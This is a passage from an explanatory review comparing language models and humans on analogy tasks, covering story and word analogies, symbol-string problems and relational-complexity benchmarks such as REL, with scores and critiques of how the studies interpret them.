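| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| Matcher on Qwen's plain events | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| YARN with Qwen | 46 | 63 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 23 | 76 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 28 | 75 | 41 |
| Matcher on Llama's plain events | 16 | 66 | 20 |
| YARN with Llama | 45 | 62 | 45 |

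Abstraction greatly improved the matcher's scores, especially on StoryAnalogy, where they rose from well below chance to well above it. But on far analogies, YARN still scored slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. People had scored 85.7 percent on StoryAnalogy's questions and about 94 percent on the far analogies.

Some of the remaining errors come from the descriptions. The model summarized "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", which leaves out why she told it. Other errors come from the matcher, which can rate "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar because they share words.

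The scoring rule also leaves out the relation between a and b. In Gentner's theory, if a causes b, then c should cause d. YARN has only indirect information about causes, from labels such as "gain", which marks a good outcome of earlier events, so it might have trouble telling the two sailor stories apart.

The prompted models could do better than the table suggests. When Qwen was given the stories' sentences and asked about their overall message, it scored 88 percent on near analogies with a direct answer, compared with 52 percent when asked to match events. On far analogies, the change of question made little difference (47 and 52 percent). YARN did best on far analogies when it reduced each story to a single general phrase, which makes sense if the answer key is based on shared messages.

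### Ranking 20 stories instead of choosing between two

Stronger models did much better. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) reported in April that the usual format of a source and two candidates was "trivially solvable" in preliminary experiments. They give no scores, and the results with Qwen and Llama a month earlier show that it wasn't trivial for every model. They switched to a harder task using the same proverb stories, after a filter for ungrammatical writing cut the number of stories from 1,315 to 872. The model reads a source and 20 candidates in random order and scores each candidate from 0 to 10. A good solver gives its highest scores to all the stories that share the source's proverb.

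The main measure is mean average precision. Suppose three of the 20 candidates are correct, and a model ranks them first, third and fourth. At each correct story, you calculate what share of the stories so far have been correct, and then you average those shares:

```
Rank 1  correct   1 of 1 = 1.00
Rank 2  wrong
Rank 3  correct   2 of 3 = 0.67
Rank 4  correct   3 of 4 = 0.75

Average precision = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.81
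```

Mean average precision is the average of this number over all the source stories. A perfect ranking scores 1. The study also reports pairwise accuracy, which is how often a correct story ranks above a wrong one.

| Model | Mean average precision | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.45 |

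The Llama models did about as well as random ordering, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.5. Their 0.35 in the first column is weaker than it looks, because random ordering would also average about 0.35 if five of the 20 candidates were correct. The paper has only a placeholder where the actual number of correct candidates should be.

McGovern and colleagues also checked whether a small model had information about the analogies that it wasn't using. They trained a probe, a simple program that tries to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. On the proverb stories, the probe for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model also reached only 0.35, and probes on single layers did about as well as one that combined all the layers. These results give no sign of unused information, though a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated way.

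The paper's title comes from a different task, in which the model has to find parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine. One set includes "satiety might thirst" and "life might die". The probe scored 0.93, while the same small model scored only 0.18 when prompted. But parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a program that used only the distance between them scored 0.98, so the probe may have picked up position rather than meaning. The task is also about style within a text, so it provides little evidence about analogies between stories.

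### How close are the newer models to people?

Neither of the 2026 studies tested people. Inani and colleagues compared newer models with people in 2025, but only on the 18 classic stories and with human data from an earlier study. Donvito and Lieto (2026) wrote in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that the literature had no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. McGovern and colleagues' test provides part of that assessment, but without a human baseline. For now, researchers can compare the newer models only with the human scores from 2023 and 2024.

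Pairwise accuracy can be roughly compared with accuracy at choosing between two stories, because ranking a correct story above a wrong one is a similar task. The research assistants chose correctly 96 percent of the time and GPT-4 68 percent, while GPT-5.2 ordered 89 percent of pairs correctly. If these figures were directly comparable, newer models would have closed about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and the research assistants, leaving perhaps seven points. The original gap would then be mainly due to the weakness of older models.

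The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because GPT-5.2 scored 20 stories at once, while the assistants compared two at a time. The mix of near and far stories may also differ. The published scores combine both kinds, so we can't tell from them whether a misleading resemblance still causes most of the errors. Some of the "wrong" candidates may also be reasonable matches, since different proverbs can have similar messages. On the other hand, the stories and their proverbs have been public since 2022, and a model that had seen them in training could recognize a proverb without comparing any stories.

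For StoryAnalogy and AnaloBench, there isn't even a rough comparison with models as strong as GPT-5.2. The 2026 scores on StoryAnalogy, 23 to 41 percent, come from 8-billion-parameter models and are about the same as those of ChatGPT and GPT-3 in 2023. A proper human baseline for the ranking task would be fairly easy to get, because twenty of these stories total roughly a thousand words, which a person can read in about five minutes.

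## How do people and models compare on relations between word meanings?

A four-term analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" has only one relation on each side, while a story contains many. Researchers write it as king:queen::man:? and call the four words A, B, C and D. The solver must work out how A relates to B and then find a D that C relates to in the same way. Language models have done well on these problems since GPT-3, and people now rate some models' answers slightly higher on average than human ones. But a solver can often find D by picking a word that goes with C, so a high score is weak evidence that the solver compared the relations. Problems that pair words with strings of symbols make this shortcut much harder, and students clearly beat the models of 2023 and 2024 on several versions of them.

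### The parallelogram account

In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To solve an analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", you take the step from A to B and repeat it from C. This leads to the point B − A + C, which forms a parallelogram with the other three.

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe later made it possible to test this idea on large vocabularies. They turn each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that occur near it in text. Words that people use in similar ways end up close together. Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers each:

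```
king = (5, 1)     queen = (5, 3)
man  = (1, 1)     woman = (1, 3)

queen - king + man = (5 - 5 + 1, 3 - 1 + 1) = (1, 3)
```

The result is exactly the vector for "woman". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the sum rarely matches a word's vector exactly, so the program picks the word with the nearest vector. It first rules out the three words in the question, which matters a lot.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, explained how the method can give the right answer even when the two pairs have no step in common. One of his examples is debug:debugging::scream:?, to which I've added invented numbers:

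```
debug  = (20, 5)    debugging = (20, 7)
scream = (5, 20)    screaming = (8, 20)    laugh = (15, 20)

debugging - debug + scream = (5, 22)

Distance from (5, 22):  scream 2.0,  screaming 3.6,  laugh 10.2
```

The step from "debug" to "debugging" is (0, 2), and the step from "scream" to "screaming" is (3, 0), so the two steps are at right angles. But the first step is so short that adding it to "scream" gives a point still close to "scream". Once the program excludes "scream", the nearest remaining word is "screaming". A program that ignored the first pair and returned the closest neighbor of "scream" would give the same answer, and Linzen recommended using such programs as a baseline.

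Real word vectors have this problem too. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that the steps in matching pairs generally differ so much that adding one pair's step to the first word of another gives a result closer to that word than to the right answer.

The method also performs worse when the words in a relation are less alike, according to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of research on analogy in psychology and computing.

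The account also fits people's judgments imperfectly. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that it matched people's judgments of how similar two relations are for only some kinds of relation. The judgments also broke the rules of geometry. For example, the distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people's ratings could change with the order of the two word pairs.

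### GPT-3 on four published tests

For the 2022 study, Webb and colleagues used every set of four-term problems they could find that came with human scores:

| Set | Problems | Options | Human scores from | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | 2 | 57 people | As good or better |
| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | 2 | 20 Yale students | As good or better |
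| SAT college entrance test | 374 | 5 | Estimated average for test takers | Better |
| Jones and colleagues | 120 | 2 | 241 Wayne State students | Similar, slightly lower |

As in the multiple-choice digit matrices, the researchers counted the option to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one. Webb and colleagues describe the 57 people in the first row as UCLA students in one passage and as online workers in another, so it isn't clear which group GPT-3 matched.

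Only some of these problems require the first pair. In love:hate::rich:?, the options are "poor" and "wealthy". Both are related to "rich", so the solver needs the first pair to know that the answer is an opposite. In vegetable:cabbage::insect:?, the options are "beetle" and "frog", and a solver could choose "beetle" without reading the first pair.

The SAT problems are harder because the solver has to choose a whole pair. For mason:stone, the options include teacher:chalk, soldier:gun and carpenter:wood. All three link a worker to something the worker uses, so the solver needs a more exact relation, which is that a mason shapes stone as a carpenter shapes wood.

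Beating the average SAT taker on analogy questions was a modest achievement, because that average is far below what people can do. *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, the Association for Computational Linguistics' list of published scores, lists the average US college applicant at 57 percent. A 2006 program had already reached 56.1 percent using statistics from text. When researchers pooled several people's votes on each question, the human score rose to 81.5 percent.

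Jones and colleagues wrote analogy problems that vary in how far apart the two word pairs are in meaning. Bowl:dish::spoon:silverware is a near problem, and wrench:tool::sad:mood is a far one. People and GPT-3 both did worse on far problems, and people did better than GPT-3 on those. GPT-3's odds of success were 3.24 times as high on near problems as on far ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.24 to 8.5). At that ratio, if it solved 70 percent of the far problems, it would solve about 88 percent of the near ones. Webb and colleagues interpret GPT-3's worse performance on far problems as a similarity to human reasoning, but a solver that relied on associations between words would probably show the same pattern.

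All the problems except the SAT ones were in a downloadable file, so GPT-3 may have seen them in training. The researchers gave it only the first pair of some problems and found no sign that it could complete the rest from memory.

### Children, adults and the missing first pair

Young children often solve analogies by association. Asked "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to what?", a four-year-old may answer "egg" instead of "chicken coop". In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models do this too. They compared six models with 14,006 children aged seven to twelve on 622 Dutch problems from an online learning game. Each problem had five answer options, all associated with the third term ("chicken" in the example above).

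The game gives children problems suited to their ability, so their raw scores aren't comparable. Instead, it estimates each child's ability (θ) and each problem's difficulty (β) on the same scale:

```
chance of a correct answer = e^(θ - β) / (1 + e^(θ - β))
```

A child whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The weakest model performed at about the level of a seven-year-old, and GPT-3 performed slightly above that of an eleven-year-old. When the researchers controlled for association, each model's level dropped by one to two years. They concluded that the models tended to solve analogies by association, as children do.

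The researchers left GPT-4 out of the comparison because it solved more than 70 percent of the problems without seeing the first pair. They suspected that their own repeated tests of earlier OpenAI models had put the problems into GPT-4's training data.

The published version, by Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), reached a more mixed conclusion. It has the same title but covers 855 problems, newer models and a group of 120 adults. In one experiment, the solvers saw only C and the options. For tripping:falling::picking up:?, they would see "picking up" with "clean", "junk", "mess", "room" and "thrift store". Several of these go well with "picking up", and only the first pair indicates that the answer should be a result. The percentages correct for five of the eight models were:

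| Model | Full problem | C only | Full problem, leaving out those solved from C | 12-year-olds on the same remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 60 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 52 |

Guessing would score 20 percent, so the best models could often find the answer from C alone. But adults scored 57 percent on the same test, so many of the problems can be solved without the first pair. A model's success without that pair therefore doesn't show that it thinks like a young child or that it ignores the first pair when it has one.

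The remaining problems, which are by definition the ones Claude got wrong from C alone, are more informative. Claude solved 80 percent of them once it had the first pair, which association with C can't explain. Seven-year-olds scored 15 percent on these problems, which is below chance, as you would expect if associations were leading them to wrong options.

The models also tended to choose different wrong options than the children did. GPT-4o's and Gemini's errors were somewhat closer to adults' errors, though only about four adults solved each problem.

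### Whose answers do people prefer?

In all of these tests, the solver picks an answer from a list. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that people and models produced themselves. The human answers came from a 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in which simpler rules, such as choosing a word similar to C, predicted people's answers better than the parallelogram account did. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the account was wrong or people were just not very good at producing analogies.

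The researchers gave the same 846 problems to six models, which answered each one 40 times. They also recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" from the largest of the three collections the problems came from. These people rated how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B, from 1 to 7.

Five of the six models scored higher than people on average, but the differences were small. GPT-5-mini led by 0.18 points, o4-mini by 0.17, and the other three by 0.08 to 0.15. Qwen3-32B scored about the same as people.

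The models' lead came from people's weaker answers. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse. On a typical problem, the most common answer made up 64 percent of human responses, compared with 85 percent for the models. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a crowd of people usually varies more than one model answering 40 times, and because the settings for the four open models cut off their least likely words.

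Models sometimes found answers that no person had given. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, they produced "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. Of 1,869 rated answers that came only from models, 217 scored higher than the best human answer. Each analogy had only eight to ten raters, so some of those higher scores are probably due to chance.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) also found that models outperformed people on an analogy task between concepts, averaging 53.4 percent to people's 32.9 percent. An average like this could hide the same pattern, in which the common answers are good but many rare ones are poor.

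Liu and colleagues take the raters' preferences as support for the parallelogram account. Using GloVe vectors, they measured how closely the step from C to D matched the step from A to B. The better a model's answers fit the parallelogram compared with people's, the larger the model's lead in the ratings. Answers closer to C had no such advantage and, if anything, did slightly worse. The raters also favored less common words, such as "monarch" over "king" for diary:person::crown:?, but fit to the parallelogram still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for word frequency.

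Similarity to C predicted people's and models' answers better overall than the parallelogram did, but the parallelogram better predicted which answers people considered good. The researchers then used other word pairs to adjust the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms more closely. After this adjustment, the share of answers that matched the program's first guess rose from 4.8 to 9.8 percent for people and from 6.3 to 13 percent for models.

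This is modest support. Even with the adjusted vectors, an answer's fit correlated with its rating at only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings. The result also provides little evidence about how the models find their answers, because the same measure worked much worse with the models' own internal vectors than with GloVe.

### From words to symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, designed problems in which the answer is a string of symbols, so a solver can't just pick a word that goes with C. This is a problem from the default condition:

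```
square     =>  C C C
rectangle  =>  c c c
circle     =>  C C
oval       =>  ?
```

A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle. Stretching the square turned capitals into small letters, so the answer is "c c". But a solver could also cover up the words and get "c c" from the symbols alone. The control conditions help to separate these two methods:

| Condition | Change to the default problem |
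|---|---|
| Reordered rows | The rows run rectangle, circle, square, oval |
| Distractor | An extra row pairs "pillow" with "A P" |
| Symbols only | There are no words |
| Unrelated words | The words are banana, fireplace, bean and plug |
| Unrelated last word | "Lime" replaces "oval" |

In one more condition, the symbols alone aren't enough:

```
pants  =>  H # H
glove  =>  X # X
torso  =>  V
foot   =>  Z
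head   =>  M
shirt  =>  V # V
hat    =>  ?
```

A shirt covers the torso, and the string for shirt is the torso's letter on both sides of a #. A hat covers the head, whose letter is M, so the answer is "M # M". Someone who looked only at the symbols would have four reasonable ways to complete a pair and would be right about 25 percent of the time.

The researchers tested 132 Brown University students, mostly undergraduates, on these problems. Each person answered four questions from one condition and saw the correct answer after each. The models' input also included the earlier questions and their correct answers. The table gives each model's odds ratio against people, calculated from the study's regression results. A value of 1 means equal performance, and a star marks a significant difference.

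| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Reordered rows | 0.19* | 0.17* | 0.10* |
| Symbols only | 1.12 | 0.40* | 0.13* |
| Unrelated words | 0.11* | 0.13* | 0.06* |
| Unrelated last word | 0.06* | 0.35* | 0.13* |
| Clothes and body parts | 0.25* | 1.24 | 0.29* |

None of the three models did significantly worse than people in the default condition, but this doesn't show that they did equally well. Only 18 people took this version, and GPT-4's odds ratio relative to people was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 1.15. If people got 85 percent right, an odds ratio of 0.46 would put GPT-4 at about 72 percent.

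Reordering the rows had little effect on people's scores but lowered those of all three models. The relations between the words were unchanged, so the models must have depended partly on the layout, as GPT-4 did when the gap moved in a digit matrix. The distractor row lowered scores by about 25 percentage points for both people and models.

GPT-4 got about 90 percent right with symbols only, so it could complete the pattern without words. When the words were unrelated, it could have ignored them and done the same thing, but its score fell far below its default level. People scored only about 15 points below their own default level, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from just 14 people across two versions of the condition.

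An unrelated last word misled people too, and their score was about 50 points lower than with symbols only. This condition is harder to interpret, because if the first three words form a pattern and the fourth is "lime", it's reasonable to think the answer should also break the pattern.

The problems about clothes and body parts are the best test of whether a solver uses the relations between words. People and Claude 3 got about 70 percent right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35 percent, not far above the 25 percent a solver could get from the symbols alone. So Claude 3 applied a relation between words to a new set of symbols about as well as students did, even though reordered rows and meaningless words lowered its accuracy.

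### Finding the property that matters

In a second experiment, 62 more people and the same models had to work out which property of a word determined its symbols. There were four kinds of problem:

| Kind | Some of the clues | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | cat => \*, ant => !, dog => \*, bee => ! | human | \* (mammal) |
| Two categories | grandfather => !, mother => \* \*, brother => ! ! ! | sister | \* \* \* (female, third generation) |
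| Number | chicken => \* \*, dog => \* \* \* \* | bee | \* \* \* \* \* \* (six legs) |
| Number and category | horse => \* \* \* \*, chicken => ! ! | human | \* \* (two legs, mammal) |

Claude 3 was not significantly different from people on any of them. GPT-4 did better than people on problems with two categories (about 70 percent correct, compared with 40), but got only 20 to 30 percent right when the answer depended on a number. It also failed a simpler check of whether it could produce the right number of characters, so its trouble was probably with counting. This fits Webb and colleagues' argument about shuffled alphabets. But trouble with counting can't explain the effect of reordered rows or unrelated words, because those changes add nothing to count.

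Human and model scores also depend on how the researchers ran the test. Small changes to the prompt moved GPT-4's score in the symbols-only condition from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent. An earlier group of online participants scored 10 to 20 points lower than the Brown students in nearly every condition of the first experiment, so the models would have looked better compared with the online group.

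Asking Claude 3 to reason step by step in under 100 words made its answers much worse. In one problem, "square" went with "E K C", "rectangle" with "E % K % C" and "circle" with "C K E". The answer for "oval" is "C % K % E", but Claude's reasoning repeatedly used the letters in the words, leading to answers such as "O K O". DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved the problem by identifying that the rectangle's string was the square's with percent signs inserted. The researchers tested R1 only on this example.

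## What happens when more things must be related at once?

A word analogy usually requires a solver to relate two words at a time, but the answers to other problems depend on many things at once. The psychologist Graeme Halford, who helped develop relational complexity as a measure of how many things must be related at once, argued that adults can relate only about four. Language models do badly on some recent problems that involve relating many more. But the study with the largest set of these problems included no human participants, and a solver could break many of the problems into small steps.

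### Counting the things in a relation

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford and his co-authors use choosing a restaurant as an example of a relation between four things: your choice and three factors it might depend on, which are your money, the importance of the occasion and your hunger. The three factors interact, so anyone predicting your choice needs to know all of them. For example, hunger might make you spend more unless you are really poor.

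The count includes only the things that must be related at once in a task's hardest step, when the task is done in the easiest way people have. Counting peas in a box takes many steps, but each step involves only the total so far and one more pea. People can therefore make a complex problem easier by splitting it into steps, which is called segmenting. They can also combine several things into one, which is called chunking. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which depends on distance and time but can be read from a dial as one number. A driver can't use that number alone to work out how the speed would change if the same trip took longer.

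Here are digit versions of the three example grids from REL, a set of test problems for language models:

```
Complexity 1       Complexity 2       Complexity 4

[7]  [7]  [7]      [1]  [4]  [7]      [2]  [5]  [3]
[7]  [7]  [7]      [2]  [5]  [8]      [5]  [1]  [4]
[7]  [7]  [?]      [3]  [6]  [?]      [1]  [2]  [?]
```

In the first grid, the solver only has to copy the 7. In the second, the solver can get 9 from just the 3 and the 6 in the last row, because the digits go up in threes. The last column also gives 9. The third grid uses the digits 1 to 5 and never repeats one in a row or column. The row rules out 1 and 2, and the column rules out 3 and 4, which leaves only 5. A solver who ignored any of those four cells would have two possible answers.

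But the solver doesn't have to think about all four cells together, because crossing out one digit at a time also works, and each step is easy. Halford's definition assumes the least demanding strategy, so the third grid's complexity may be lower than 4. Similarly, the digit matrices with five rules that GPT-3 solved weren't necessarily very complex, since a solver could apply the rules one by one.

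### How many variables can people relate?

To find how many variables people can relate at once, psychologists need problems that people can't easily split up. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by 2 points if the cakes are chocolate and by 5 points if they are carrot. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavor. If flavor changes the preference for fresh cakes more when the cakes are iced than when they are plain, the interaction is three-way.

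The researchers tested 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience with this kind of data. Each problem showed made-up results as a bar graph, and participants had to complete a sentence to describe the interaction correctly. Every variable had two values, so each additional variable doubled the number of bars. To keep the amount of reading similar, the researchers compared one three-way interaction, which has eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions that have eight bars in total. They matched four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones in the same way.

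Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. They also became less confident as the problems got more complex, and one said "I kept losing information", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment.

This is good evidence that even experienced people struggle with four interacting variables, but the number of variables may not be the only cause. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford described four-way interactions as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars". The harder problems therefore had higher-order relations as well as more variables, so the experiment can't show which of these two meanings of "higher-order" explains the difficulty.

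The limit also rises with age. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* puts it at two things for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. Halford and his co-authors called it a soft limit. *Why is capacity limited?* (1998), a commentary on their theory, treated the distinction between parallel and serial processes as a problem for the theory. That distinction is also the main difficulty in interpreting results from language models.

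### Number grids, DNA and molecules

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on problems from algebra, biology and chemistry. The aim was to separate relational complexity from what the paper calls operand complexity, which is how hard it is to identify each of the things in a relation. For example, replacing a five-digit number with a 20-digit one raises operand complexity without adding anything to relate.

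The algebra problems are grids of numbers, or stacks of grids, with one number missing and eight possible answers. Guessing would score 12.5 percent.

| Rule | Complexity, as REL counts it | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | Almost perfect |
| Each row goes up or down in equal steps | 2 | Almost perfect |
| Each row has the same numbers in a different order | Length of the row | Claude and Gemini near chance on 30-by-30 grids |
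| The last number combines the others in its row | Length of the row | At best 21% on 9-by-9 grids |
| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small stacks, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small stacks, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbors, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12% |

Here is one of the row-sum problems, the fourth kind in the table:

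```
723    38   761
152   204   356
233   279     ?
```

The solver has to work out whether to add or subtract each column, and the choice is the same in every row. Adding works in the first row, where 723 + 38 = 761, and also in the second, so the answer is 233 + 279 = 512. The researchers give this problem a complexity of 3 because each row has three numbers.

On sums of four or five earlier numbers, all three models did better with a larger stack, which contains more numbers but also more examples of the rule. This supports the researchers' view that the amount of material isn't the main obstacle.

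The main biology task is about homoplasy, where distantly related species share a stretch of DNA that they didn't inherit from a recent common ancestor. The model gets the DNA sequences and a family tree, and must name every species in the group that shares the pattern. The task's complexity is measured by the number of species in that group. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 35 percent with four species and 1 percent with 25.

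In the first of the three main chemistry tasks, the model decides whether all the molecules in a list are isomers, meaning they have the same atoms connected differently. In the second, it finds the largest piece that all the molecules share. In the third, it gets some of the isomers of a formula and has to list the rest, 29 on average. The models scored 65.7 percent on the first task, 38.1 percent on the second and 26.0 percent on the third. The first two tasks both have a complexity of 2, so the researchers attribute the gap between their scores to operand complexity.

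The paper's summary figures mix two kinds of percentage:

| Comparison | Reported drop | Kind of drop |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, complexity 3 to 9 | 45% | Not specified |
| Homoplasy, complexity 5 to 20 | 93% | Relative |
| Chemistry, first task to third | 39.7% | Percentage points |

The homoplasy figure must be relative, because a score of around 35 percent can't fall by 93 points. A relative drop of 93 percent would take a score of 30 percent down to about 2 percent. The chemistry figure is an absolute difference, 65.7 minus 26.0. It is a poor measure of relational complexity because the third task also has the hardest operands, by the researchers' own labels, and the first is a yes-or-no question, on which guessing would score 50 percent.

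### Did more reasoning help?

The researchers raised the models' reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5.2 and Claude each gained about three percentage points on sums of four earlier numbers. On 9-by-9 row sums, GPT-5.2 rose from 15.2 to 17.6 percent and Claude from 15.2 to 16.8, so both stayed close to chance. The chemistry scores changed by an average of 0.4 percent.

A worked example helped a little more, raising the chemistry scores by 3 to 7 points when there were fewer than 20 molecules. The order of the three tasks stayed the same.

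The researchers also let GPT-5.4 use a chemistry program when listing missing isomers, but it found only 9.4 percent of them. On questions with fewer than 20 molecules, 64 percent of the isomers it listed were correct, but it found only 11 percent of the missing ones. These figures imply that it listed about six molecules when about 33 were missing. It seems to have stopped early, which is a different failure from confusing the relations between molecules.

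### Many things at once, or a long calculation?

The researchers conclude that the models have trouble holding many things together in a single relation. But a problem can involve many things without requiring this. For example, you can add 29 numbers by keeping a running total. Halford and his co-authors treat addition as a relation between three things (two numbers and their sum), so a long row sum is a chain of steps, each with a complexity of 3.

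REL itself uses this reasoning in chemistry. It gives the isomer question a complexity of 2 however long the list is, because the solver can remember one formula and check the molecules one at a time. The same rule would give a row of reordered numbers in algebra a low complexity, because the solver can look for each number in turn to find the missing one.

Row sums also become harder to work out as the grid grows, because every column except the last could have a plus or a minus. That gives four possible patterns in a 3-by-3 grid, 256 in a 9-by-9 grid and more than 500 million in a 30-by-30 grid. There are faster methods than trying every pattern, but they still take a lot of arithmetic. A model that ran out of tokens while working out the signs would get the problem wrong even if it could relate any number of things.

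The appendix has a direct comparison between the two kinds of algebra problem that get more complex as the rows get longer. These are the percentages correct when every number had five digits:

| Problem | Complexity | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered numbers, 9-by-9 | 9 | 91.2 | 75.2 |
| Row sum, 3-by-3 | 3 | 24.8 | 20.8 |

Both models did far better on the reordered rows than on the row sums, even though the reordered rows are supposed to be three times as complex. Unless the table has a labeling mistake, something other than complexity must be making row sums hard. The models were told to return only the missing number, which may have made them less likely to work it out, but they solved the reordered rows under the same instruction.

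The researchers also read some of Claude's reasoning about reordered numbers. Claude often went back and forth between several rules until it ran out of tokens. When it did settle on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number. Its difficulty therefore seems to be in choosing a rule rather than applying it.

The neighbor sums have a similar problem. The paper counts six neighbors, but its published method for generating the grids adds only four. If four is right, these problems have the same complexity as sums of four earlier numbers, on which the models scored at least 56 percent. The difference in scores would then probably come from the rule, because the solver has to discover that each total is replaced with its remainder after division by 7.

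In the homoplasy task, the scoring could produce most of the decline. A model gets credit only if it names every species in the group and no others, so each extra species is another chance to make a mistake. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to work through the task in four steps. The table compares the actual scores with those of an imaginary model that makes an independent decision about each species in the group:

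| Percentage correct, by number of species | 4 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, actual | 45 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Imaginary model, right about each species 82% of the time | 45 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompt, actual | 65 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Imaginary model, right about each species 90% of the time | 66 | 35 | 12 | 7 |

The researchers interpret the shrinking benefit of the step-by-step prompt as a sign that the model can't relate many species at once. But the imaginary model shows much the same pattern without relating any of them. This match shouldn't be taken too literally, because real errors won't be fully independent and the actual scores probably come from a small number of questions. Gemini's typical mistake with large groups was to find some of the species and leave out others, which does fit the imaginary model. Giving partial credit for each correct species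 would be an easy way to test this explanation.

To test other explanations, the researchers measured how much of the variation in homoplasy scores came from prompt length, DNA length, the share of the DNA that the pattern took up, and the distance between species. The number of species in the group mattered more than any of these for all three models. This shows that larger groups are harder, but not whether the models are overloaded or make more mistakes because they have more species to name.

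REL's best evidence for the researchers' conclusion may be a second biology task, which is very similar to the bar graphs from 2005. The model sees how well a protein works with every combination of several mutations and chooses the best description of how the mutations interact. There is only one answer to choose, so the scoring doesn't get stricter as mutations are added. GPT-5.2 was the only model tested:

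| Mutations | Combinations in the table | Percentage correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 77–83 | 33 |
| 3 | 8 | 16–35 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 40–47 | 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 13–16 | 25 |
| 6 | 64 | 7–12 | 25 |

The ranges cover different proteins. GPT-5.2 had great difficulty beyond two mutations, but it did better with four than with three, so complexity can't be the only influence. With five and six, it scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so it may have favored a particular wrong description. The amount of arithmetic grows here too, because each added mutation doubles the size of the table.

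These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Halford's participants, who reached chance at five variables. Those participants read bar graphs designed to be clear, while GPT-5.2 had to compare measurements with six decimal places. REL tested no people on any of its tasks, so its results show a limit of the tested models but don't establish a gap between models and humans. If Halford is right, people can't relate nine numbers or 20 species at once either, and would have to solve these problems in steps.

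### The friend of the parent of Amber

A different test does include people. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, used the Personal Relation Task, in which the solver follows a chain of relationships between people. Here are some of the facts from a simplified version:

```
the enemy of Amber = Dana       the friend of Amber = Christina
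the enemy of Dana  = Amber      the friend of Dana  = Bryan
```

To find the friend of Amber's enemy, the solver looks up Amber's enemy, Dana, and then Dana's friend, Bryan. The full version has six people and also includes parents and children.

The researchers define complexity as the number of relations plus one, so this question has a complexity of 3. Halford's measure instead counts how many things must be related at once. Each lookup here connects just two people, and the solver can forget Amber after finding Dana, so a longer chain adds steps without making any single step more complex.

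Half of the questions required the solver to name the person, and the other half required a formula such as friend(enemy(Amber)). The researchers also wrote a version of each question that replaced the names and relationships with arbitrary letters, so Amber might become h and "friend" might become x.

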